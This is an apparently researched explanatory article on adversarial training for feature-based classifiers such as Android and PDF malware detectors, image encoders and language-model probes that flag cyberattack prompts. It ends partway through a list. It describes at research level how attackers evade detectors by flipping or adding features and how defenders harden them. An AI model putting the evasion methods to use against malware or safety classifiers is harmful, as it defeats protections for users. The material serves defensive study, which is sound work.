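# Adversarial training of classifiers on extracted features, and how well it holds against new attacks

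## Feature extractors, classifiers and the attacks on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless) harder to fool deliberately. The developer repeatedly searches for changes to the training examples that cause the worst errors, then updates the classifier on the changed examples. Many classifiers work from features, a list of numbers that a separate step extracts from a program, photograph or message. The developer can then run the training attack directly on the numbers, while a real attacker has to alter the original program, photograph or message. The developer also can't easily tell in advance how much of the protection will carry over to attacks they never tried.

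Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled the words that filters penalised and added words typical of legitimate mail. Early attempts to evade malware detectors date from the same few years. The subject attracted wide interest only in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks mislabel images after changes almost invisible to a person. They had been trying to interpret the networks and had expected the changes to be large. Such altered inputs are still called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016)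 applied the image methods to malware. Their neural networks classified Android apps with up to 97% accuracy, and by adding entries to one file in each malicious app they got up to 85% of them past a detector.

### The two-step classifier

A feature extractor φ maps a raw object z to a feature vector x = φ(z), and a classifier h, called the head, maps x to a label. The whole system is h(φ(z)). Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) define the same two functions in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* and call the set of real objects the problem space. A problem-space attack changes z, and φ computes the new features from the changed object. A feature-space attack changes x directly, so the new features may not match any real object.

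Drebin, an Android malware detector, is a simple example. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked and then hardened it in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* Its extractor searches an app's manifest (the file that lists permissions and components) and compiled code for strings such as a network address or the permission to send text messages. Each string has a fixed position in x, which holds 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if not. The head is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and flags the app as malware if the total is zero or more. Binary vectors like this are still the dominant design for Android, according to McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) in *REPLICANT*.

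For images, φ is often a large pretrained network, called the encoder, whose weights the developer leaves frozen. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on unlabeled images, and a single pass through it produces features good enough for several tasks at once. The head on top may be a single linear layer. Biggio and Roli describe an earlier example of this design, the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, which took features from the next-to-last layer of a deep network and trained a separate classifier on them to distinguish 28 objects, including cups and detergents.

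The extractor can also be a language model. Such a model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of activations for every token at every layer. A probe is a small classifier on those activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag prompts that asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one layer in the middle of the model. Their simplest baseline scores a prompt of n tokens as

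(1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation vector of token j and w a vector of learned weights. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so x here is just the mean of the xⱼ. A score above a chosen threshold can trigger a safeguard.

### Why developers extract features, and what they lose

Cost is one reason. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added expense, whereas running a second model of comparable size on every prompt could double the cost. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Training can also take less compute. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on vision models, ran the encoder over the images once, stored the resulting vectors, and fitted classification heads on them. This helps explain the appeal of feature-space attacks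 in training, because an attack on the features x can use the stored vectors, while an attack on the input z has to pass through φ at every step.

Reuse also helps when labelled examples are scarce. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) describes the basic method, fixed-feature transfer, which uses a model trained on one dataset as the extractor for another and fits a simple, often linear, model on top. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) recommends reusing a robust extractor when labels are few or adversarial training from scratch takes too much computation. Extractors can also turn apps and prompts of different lengths into the fixed number of inputs that a linear head needs. Drebin's fixed list of strings and the average over tokens both do this.

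Feature extraction discards information. Drebin's extractor gives two apps with the same strings the same x, however differently they behave, so no classifier head, robust or not, can separate them. Averaging over tokens also loses information, since a short harmful passage in a long prompt barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues built one of their probes around the highest-scoring tokens for this reason.

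Extraction can also make attacks harder. A string lookup has no gradient, so an attacker can't use one to find which small edit to a file would lower the score. It also has no inverse, so a feature-space attack may return a vector that no working program would produce, which McFadden and colleagues call the inverse mapping problem. Image encoders, by contrast, are differentiable from end to end, and an attacker with a copy can follow the gradient through φ to the pixels. Language models fall in between, because the gradient reaches the token vectors but the attacker still has to choose whole tokens.

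### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished classifier so that it gets the wrong label. For Drebin, Demontis and colleagues define this as finding, among all permitted modifications z′ of a malicious app z, the one that minimises the malware score of φ(z′). In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the developer trains a faulty classifier. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a variant, the backdoor, in which the classifier works normally until a chosen pattern appears, such as a pair of glasses on a face. Adversarial training mainly defends against evasion.

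### Perturbation sets and budgets

An attacker with no limits could avoid detection by replacing the malware with a harmless calculator app. Any statement about robustness therefore needs a perturbation set, which is the collection of changes the attacker may make to a given input, and usually a budget ε that caps their size. Size is usually measured with a norm. For example, if an attack changes a vector of three features by δ = (3, −4, 0), the change has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4.

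| Norm | How to compute it | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 4 |

With ε = 5, the L2 and L∞ sets allow this change and the L1 set forbids it.

The choice of norm determines what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli explain that on images, L2 and L∞ attacks spread faint changes over all the pixels, while L1 attacks change a few pixels strongly, like grains of salt and pepper. A common setting for images is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which allows every colour value to change at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The standard way to search for an attack within such a limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and returns to the nearest allowed point whenever a step exceeds the limit. Adversarial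 training runs a search of this kind inside the training loop.

When features are zeros and ones, the L1 norm of a change counts the flipped features and L2 is the square root of that count. L∞ is 1 whether one feature flips or all of them do, so it can't limit the number of changes. Malware researchers tend to cap that number directly and add rules about whether features can be added or removed. Demontis and colleagues compare an attacker who can only add features with one who can also remove features from the compiled code. Adding is easier because an app can carry code that never runs, whereas deleting a call may break the malware.

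A small budget on x can also allow a large change in z. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, within L∞ 8/255, a change that a viewer would hardly notice. The features that a head would receive from the attacked images were almost at right angles to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 for the base-size encoder (1 would mean the same direction).

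### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack. Pulfer and colleagues put a linear head on the same base-size DINOv2 encoder and measured 83.4% clean accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Under a 30-step PGD attack at L∞ 8/255, robust accuracy was 0.0%. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. An attack can miss harmful changes that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

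Security researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier mislabels. The denominator needs checking because it depends on which inputs the researchers attack. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious apps, and an attack gets 45 of those 90 past it. If the researchers attack only the 90 apps that the detector caught, the success rate is 50%. But 55 of the 100 apps now go undetected, so robust accuracy on malware is 45%. None of these numbers includes false alarms on benign apps, which have to be measured separately.

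Testing at a single attack budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, because the classifier with better accuracy on clean data may lose it at a smaller budget.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the extractor, the trained weights and the training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the output. In the strict version that McFadden and colleagues study, that output is a label with no confidence score. A grey-box attacker knows some details of the system. Attackers without the weights often train a stand-in classifier, called a surrogate, on similar data and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. Pulfer and colleagues point out that public encoders make this easier, since the attacker can download the likely φ and only has to guess the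 head.

Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has no knowledge of the target. Padding malware with code that never runs won't help it evade a detector that analyzes programs as they run, so even a black-box attacker has to know roughly what kind of features the target uses.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The case for requiring such attacks rests on episodes like one from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of samples, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinear transformation. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this nonlinear one. An attack that followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient later evaded the detector.

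An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. Pulfer and colleagues defend DINOv2 by adding ten secret learned vectors to the encoder's input, which raises the base-size model's score under attack from 0.0% to 50.0%. They call the attack white-box because the attacker has the encoder's weights. But the attack computes its images without the secret vectors, so the 50.0% does not estimate how well the model would do against an attacker who had obtained or approximated them.

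### Four senses of "unseen"

If a developer trains an image head against PGD at L∞ 8/255 and reports that it resists unseen attacks, that could mean at least four things, some much harder than others.

A new attack can use **a better search algorithm within the same set** of allowed changes. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs two versions of PGD and two attacks of other designs, and takes the worst result for each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, report that AutoAttack improved on the original papers' evaluations in almost every case. Evaluations in this field usually err by overestimating robustness. A defence that fails against AutoAttack was never robust to all the changes in its own perturbation set. In the theory of *Adversarially Robust Learning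 with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), training against an imperfect attacker likewise guarantees robustness only to that specific attacker.

The attacker makes the same kind of change as in training but with a **larger budget**, such as 16/255, or 50 added app features when training stopped at 10. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) notes that the threat level at test time is often unknown or shifting, while ordinary adversarial training fits a separate model for each budget.

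An attacker can use a new kind of change, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours or adding artificial fog. A slight rotation can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so training on changes within that limit gives no assurance against rotation. Similarly, a malware attacker who could previously only add features may find a way to remove them. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) models this with one list of attacks that the learner knows about and another of attacks that the adversary can use.

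A classifier can face data from a new source, such as photographs from another camera or next year's apps, even when the attack is exactly the one used in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests new data and new attacks separately, with 23 shifts in the data and 6 unforeseen threat models. In real deployments the two are mixed. Malware, for example, changes over time partly because its writers are trying to avoid detection, as McFadden and colleagues observe. Kramár and colleagues kept both long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) out of their probes' training data, so that the long prompts test the probes on new data and the jailbreaks test them on a new kind of attack.

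Papers disagree on what counts as an unforeseen attack. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls an adversary unforeseen only if its perturbation set strictly contains the one used in training, which makes it strictly stronger. It notes that earlier papers applied the word to any attack absent from training, even where the training attack was stronger and already covered much of the test. A more useful definition of an unseen attack is one whose type, budget or required capability the developer kept out of both training and tuning. A new search algorithm within the trained perturbation set does not count as unseen, and neither does new data alone. A developer who picks among several trained models by their scores against a fog attack has in effect trained against that attack, which is why the definition includes tuning.

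## Robust training objectives on a feature vector

Ordinary training looks for head weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the head's answer moves away from the true label y. Adversarial training uses the same loss but measures it after an attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. For a head on extracted features, the objective is

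min over θ of the average, over training examples (z, y), of max over δ ∈ S of L(h_θ(φ(z) + δ), y)

where S is the perturbation set and δ a change to the feature vector. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the loss stays small for every δ in S, no attack within S can succeed, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to find it. That guarantee covers real attackers only if S contains the feature changes that they can actually cause.

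The idea of preparing for the worst case is much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. McFadden and colleagues (2026) still use this worst-case objective for Android malware detectors, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, call adversarial training the de facto approach to robustness.

One training step goes like this:

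1. Take a small batch of examples and compute x = φ(z) for each, or read the stored vectors if φ is frozen.
2. Hold the head fixed and search, for each x, for the change δ in S that gives the highest loss.
3. Compute the loss at the attacked vector x′ = x + δ, keeping the original label y.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next batch needs a new search, because the head has changed and its weak points may have changed too. In step 4 the developer treats x′ as an ordinary training example and ignores that it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses. If x′ is the true worst case, a small step that lowers the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search only finds approximate maxima, but the method works in practice.

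### Projected gradient descent

A neural-network head has no simple formula for its worst case, so the developer has to search for it. For an L∞ budget ε, PGD runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point x′ with every feature within ε of its value in x.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to x′. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the harmful direction: x′ ← x′ + α·sign(g).
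4. If a feature has gone more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and return x′.

With an L2 budget, step 3 moves along g itself, scaled to length α, and step 4 shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained image classifiers with ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

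PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. The evidence comes from images with an L∞ budget, where every feature can move smoothly. They also found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, so a very small head on a fixed extractor may not always be able to become robust.

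### The exact answer for a linear head

A linear head scores x as w·x + b. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the head is right. A change δ adds y·w·δ to the margin, which is the sum of y·wⱼ·δⱼ over the features. Under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose each δⱼ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The most harmful choice is δⱼ = −ε·y·sign(wⱼ), which lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|. Adding up the features gives

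worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

With w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, the clean margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and ‖w‖₁ = 3. The attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second.

| ε | Attacked features | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | (0.6, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 1.1) | −0.3 | 0.85 |

The label flips when ε exceeds 1.5/3 = 0.5. PGD and a single step of FGSM would both find the same points, because the gradient of a linear head never changes direction.

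The developer can therefore skip the search and train on the formula. Feng and Paudice write the adversarial logistic loss for one example, omitting b, as ln(1 + exp(−y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). One gradient step at ε = 0.4, with b fixed and a learning rate of 1, moves w from (2, −1) to about (2.26, −0.62). This raises the worst-case margin from 0.3 to 0.80, compared with 0.49 after an ordinary step on the clean example.

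Training can be slow even with a formula. Feng and Paudice studied data that a linear head can separate even under attack. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the direction with the largest worst-case margin, but the error shrinks only like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps. Increasing t from a thousand to a million lowers that ratio from 0.28 to 0.19.

### Where robust training puts the weight

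A common intuition is that a robust head should spread its weight over many features, so that an attacker has to change many of them. Whether training does this depends on the attack budget. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attack adds a penalty on the weights, measured in the dual of the attack's norm. The same pairing of norms holds for a linear classifier.

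| Attacker's budget | Loss of margin | Tendency of the weights | Label flips in the example at |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: all features a little | ε‖w‖₁ | many become exactly zero | ε = 0.50 |
| L2: limited total distance | ε‖w‖₂ | large ones shrink | ε = 0.67 |
| L1: a few features a lot | ε‖w‖∞ | sizes become more equal | ε = 0.75 |

L∞ training makes weights sparse because each unit of weight adds the feature's evidence to the worst-case margin but subtracts ε. Training therefore removes weight from features whose evidence is usually smaller than ε. In the worked example at ε = 0.4, the first feature contributes 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2 to the worst-case margin and the second contributes 1 × (−0.5 − 0.4) = −0.9.

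Ribeiro and colleagues saw this in data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, such as age, body mass index and blood measurements. L∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the Lasso, a standard regression method that penalises ‖w‖₁ to drop variables. Past a certain budget, all the weights became zero, leaving a model that was perfectly stable but useless because it ignored its input.

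Training against an L1 attack favors heads that spread their weight across features. Suppose ten features all equal 1, and compare a head with weight 1 on one feature to a head with weight 0.1 on each. Both have a margin of 1. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.5 cuts both margins to 0.5. An L1 attack with a budget of 1 cuts the concentrated head's margin to 0 but the spread head's only to 0.9.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on spam and on malicious PDF files, where attackers want to change few words or keywords. They trained support vector machines (SVMs) with different penalties on 250 legitimate and 250 malicious samples. The SVM that penalised ‖w‖∞ lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features, but it used almost every feature, which is demanding for a small device. They therefore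 proposed a mixed penalty, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, in which raising ρ increases security but leaves fewer weights at zero.

### Sec-SVM: a limit on every weight

Sec-SVM applies the same reasoning to Drebin, the Android malware detector with a linear classifier. The ordinary SVM minimises ½‖w‖₂² plus C times the sum of max(0, 1 − margin) over the training apps. Demontis and colleagues kept this objective and added a lower and upper bound on each weight. After each training step, the algorithm resets any weight outside its bounds to the nearest bound. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) uses a simpler version that limits the absolute value of every weight to the same maximum, k.

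Flipping a binary feature changes the score by the size of its weight, so K flips can lower the score by at most K times the largest weight. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An app with a score of 5 could evade the plain SVM with two or three flips, but would need at least ten against Sec-SVM.

Demontis and colleagues tested the plain SVM and Sec-SVM on 10,000 features, with an attacker who knew all the weights and could both add and remove features. They set the threshold so that 1% of benign apps were flagged. The detection rate fell to 60% after two changed features for the plain SVM and after fifteen for Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the plain SVM.

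Sec-SVM has no attack inside its training loop, so it takes little more computation to train than an ordinary SVM. The developer simulates evasion attacks on validation data only to choose the bounds. Sec-SVM is still used as a robust linear model, and it is one of the seven detectors that McFadden and colleagues attack.

### When features can only be added

If an attacker can add properties to a program but not remove them, the perturbation set contains every binary vector that has a 1 wherever x does. A linear head again has an exact worst case, in which the attacker adds the absent features with the most negative weights, since these push the score furthest toward benign.

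Suppose an attacker can add features to a malicious app but not remove them. The app has a score of 1.5, and four absent features have weights −0.9, −0.5, −0.4 and +0.8. Adding the first two lowers the score to 0.1, and the app is still caught. Adding the third lowers it to −0.3, and the app gets through. Large positive weights do no harm here because the attacker can't remove their features. This explains why, in the PDF experiment of Demontis, Russu and colleagues, the SVM with the mixed penalty resisted the attack better than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. The attacker in that experiment could only increase keyword counts. Sec-SVM lets the developer handle this asymmetry directly by setting tighter bounds on the weights that matter to the attacker.

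With a neural-network head the search is harder. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, worked with Windows programs and 22,761 features, each recording whether a program contains a certain system call. A program with 100 of these calls has 2^22,661 possible versions with added calls. PGD can't be used unchanged, since half a system call makes no sense. They tried four searches that use the gradient as a guide but return a binary vector:

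- **Fixed rounding** lets features take values between 0 and 1 during 50 gradient steps of 0.02, then rounds each one at a fixed threshold.
- **Random rounding** takes the same steps but draws a random threshold for each feature, so 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.
- **Many flips** stays on binary vectors and, at each step, flips every feature whose effect on the loss is at least the root-mean-square effect.
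- **One flip** changes only the most harmful feature at each step.

All four restore any original feature the search removed. The two flipping methods also keep the most harmful vector they visited. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) still describes fixed and random rounding as the two main ways to get back to binary features.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one network with each search and attacked only the malware in each batch, since people who write benign programs have no reason to want them labeled as malware. They then tested every network against every search and against the earlier attack of Grosse and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of malware that went undetected.

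| Search used in training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many flips | One flip | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many flips | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One flip | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

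Each network resists the search it was trained on, but the network trained on single flips is nearly defenceless against the other searches, probably because 50 single flips add at most 50 features, while the others can add thousands. The attacker's abilities are the same in every column, so these failures come from weak searches during training. Random rounding did best, and training with it exposed the network to about four times as many distinct malware vectors as ordinary training. It also raised the share of benign programs wrongly flagged as malware from 8.2% to 11.8%.

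### What ε means depends on the scale

The worked example assumed that a change of 0.4 means the same thing for both features. Suppose the developer records the first feature in units ten times smaller. Its value becomes 10 and its weight 0.2, so the head gives every input the same score as before. But ‖w‖₁ drops from 3 to 1.2, and an attack with ε = 0.6 lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.78 rather than to −0.3. The classifier is no safer, because the smaller drop comes from shrinking the attacker's budget for the first feature, from 0.6 to 0.06 in the old units.

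Developers often divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that ε becomes a fraction of the feature's normal variation. This is reasonable for measurements on different scales, but works badly for binary features. Adding a property found in half of all apps (standard deviation 0.5) counts as a change of 2, while adding one found in 1% of apps (standard deviation about 0.1) counts as a change of 10, even if each takes the attacker one line of code. Developers can instead give each feature its own budget εⱼ, based on what the attacker can do. The penalty for a linear head then becomes the sum of εⱼ|wⱼ|.

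Scale also matters if the developer trains the extractor along with the head. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged, but a perturbation of fixed size ε then changes the head's output only a tenth as much. Training can lower the loss this way without making the system more robust, but freezing the extractor prevents such rescaling.

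Sometimes no norm on the features measures the attacker's effort well. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used features that record which paths exist in a PDF's internal tree of objects. Editing the metadata branch can change at most 4 features, while editing the pages branch can change up to 1,195. They measured attacks by the number of top-level branches edited, so each of these edits counts as one.

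Comparing budgets between datasets has the same difficulty. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) divide the length of each attack by the distance from the original example to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means the attack moved the example by the same distance as that neighbour is from it.

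### Training, retraining and fine-tuning

Researchers use "adversarial training" for several procedures that need very different amounts of computation, and Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three of them.

| Procedure | When the developer computes attacks | What the head learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | for every batch, against the current head | attacked examples, sometimes mixed with originals |
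| Adversarial retraining | once, or once per round, against a finished head | originals plus a stored set of attacked examples |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | only in the last epochs | originals first, then attacked examples |

Dyrmishi and colleagues say adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training, and Zhang and colleagues say it typically takes more than 10 times as much. Most of the extra computation comes from the number of PGD steps, since each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. With stored features and a small head, the extra computation may not matter.

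Adversarial fine-tuning after normal training saves most of the compute. If an adversarial epoch takes as much compute as 10 normal ones, 18 normal epochs followed by 2 adversarial ones take as much as 38 normal epochs, compared with 200 for 20 adversarial epochs.

Retraining requires computing even fewer attacks, and it works for models without gradients, such as forests of decision trees. However, the stored attacks go out of date once the model changes. In the worked example, the worst point for w = (2, −1) at ε = 0.4 was (0.6, 0.9). If retraining produces the head w = (1, 1), the margin at that stored point is 1.5, but a new search would find (0.6, 0.1), where the margin is only 0.7. Further rounds of attack and retraining reduce this problem, and adversarial training is the limiting case, with a new round for every batch.

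When an attack is slow, retraining can be the only practical choice. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds for a PGD attack on one malware feature vector and 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which modifies the actual Windows program. For 10,000 programs, PGD would take 20 seconds and AIMED more than five days, and adversarial training would repeat the attack in every epoch. The gap is much smaller for text, where an attack that misspells words takes 0.15 seconds and one that substitutes synonyms takes 0.7.

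Adversarial training can also raise the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to train malware detectors on attacked examples, which raised it to 67% and 85%. They blame attacks without a proper limit, which can make malware vectors so similar to benign ones that the head learns to flag both. When they retrained a PDF classifier on edits to one or two branches, the rate stayed at or below 0.15%.

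### TRADES

Standard adversarial training asks for the correct label at the attacked point and gives the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two parts. Some examples are wrong even without an attack. Others are right, but so close to the decision boundary that an attack can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

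L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f gives the classifier's predicted probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean example. The second measures how far an attack can move the prediction from its clean value, whatever the true label is. A larger 1/λ gives more weight to stability.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the second term as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a head gives a clean file a 90% chance of being malicious and the attacked file 60%, the divergence is 0.23. If it gives both 90%, the divergence is zero, even if the file is benign. The second term can therefore use unlabelled data, but only the first term trains the head to classify correctly. The attack has to start slightly away from x, because the divergence and its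 gradient are both zero at x.

Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They attacked with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the same range of settings lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network on CIFAR-10 and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, against 47.0% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower. All these robust accuracy scores come from PGD, so a stronger attack could lower them.

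### Verified training

Verified training replaces the search for a bad change with a calculation that covers every change in the set. For a linear head, the formula with ε‖w‖₁ already does this. For a neural network, the developer gives each feature a range of possible values and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. Training then lowers the worst loss within that range, alongside the ordinary loss. Chen and colleagues did this for a PDF malware classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units. Their two rules were that the network must still detect a malicious file after any insertion under a single top-level branch, and after any deletion within one. The resulting network had 99.74% clean accuracy and a 0.56% false positive rate, compared with 99.95% and 0.07% for ordinary training, and took 84 minutes to train instead of less than one. The calculation proved that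 99.68% of malicious test files were safe from any deletion in one branch, 91.86% from any insertion in one branch, and 85.28% from deletions in two branches. These are lower bounds on robust accuracy, because the computed ranges include outputs that no real change can cause, whereas a score against PGD is an upper bound. For a network retrained on attacked examples of the same two kinds, the calculation could not prove any file safe from insertions in one branch, although a gradient attack within that limit still failed on 84.6% of files. The proofs also apply only to changes in the chosen set. When Chen and colleagues hid malicious code inside benign PDFs, which neither rule covers, the verified network missed all 250 files.

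## When changed features match no real input

The verified PDF network missed all 250 hidden attacks because its perturbation set left out a kind of change that attackers can make. A perturbation set can also contain changes nobody can make. PGD adjusts each feature separately, but the features of a program or a network connection depend on one another, and many combinations of values never occur.

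To use an attacked vector x′, an attacker has to find a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x′, which is called the inverse mapping problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues point out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) that there may be several such objects or none. Without a gradient through φ, the attacker has to edit the program, extract its features again and see what changed. Ling and colleagues add that an edited Windows program has to keep a valid file format, still run and do its harm.

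### A PGD step that breaks a constraint

Dyrmishi and colleagues give a simple example from botnet detection. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and detectors look for its traffic in summaries of network connections. If a summary includes the total bytes sent, the number of connections and the bytes per connection, then every real record satisfies

total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

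For example, a malicious record might have 10 connections of 500 bytes each, or 5,000 bytes in total. The developer divides total bytes, number of connections and bytes per connection by their standard deviations, which are 5,000, 10 and 250. A linear head then gives the scaled features weights of +2, −1 and +1, with a higher score meaning more suspicious traffic. With an L∞ budget of 0.2 standard deviations, an attack can change total bytes by up to 1,000, connections by up to 2 and bytes per connection by up to 50.

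| Attack | Total bytes | Connections | Bytes per connection | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4,000 | 12 | 450 | −0.80 |
| PGD, then correct the total | 5,400 | 12 | 450 | −0.24 |
| Best valid record within the budget | 4,050 | 9 | 450 | −0.48 |
| Best valid record without removing connections | 4,500 | 10 | 450 | −0.40 |

PGD's record is impossible, because 12 connections of 450 bytes make 5,400 bytes. Correcting the total afterwards undoes most of the attack. A search that satisfies the equation from the start lowers the score twice as much as the corrected attack, and it removes one connection, whereas PGD adds two. In the last row, the attacker also can't reduce the number of connections, a rule that *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) applies to botnet data.

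Training can still be useful when the budget includes impossible examples, because the budget also contains the valid records. But the head has to withstand a drop of 0.80 when no real attack can exceed 0.48, and it may lose clean accuracy as a result. Real attacks that fall outside the budget are a more serious problem.

### What a realistic attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that the designer of a problem-space attack should state explicitly:

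- **Available transformations** are the edits that the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the edited object still does its job. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this through a set of tests on which both versions must give the same results.
- **Plausibility** means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one. Altered source code, for instance, should look as if a programmer wrote it. Checking this often requires human judges.
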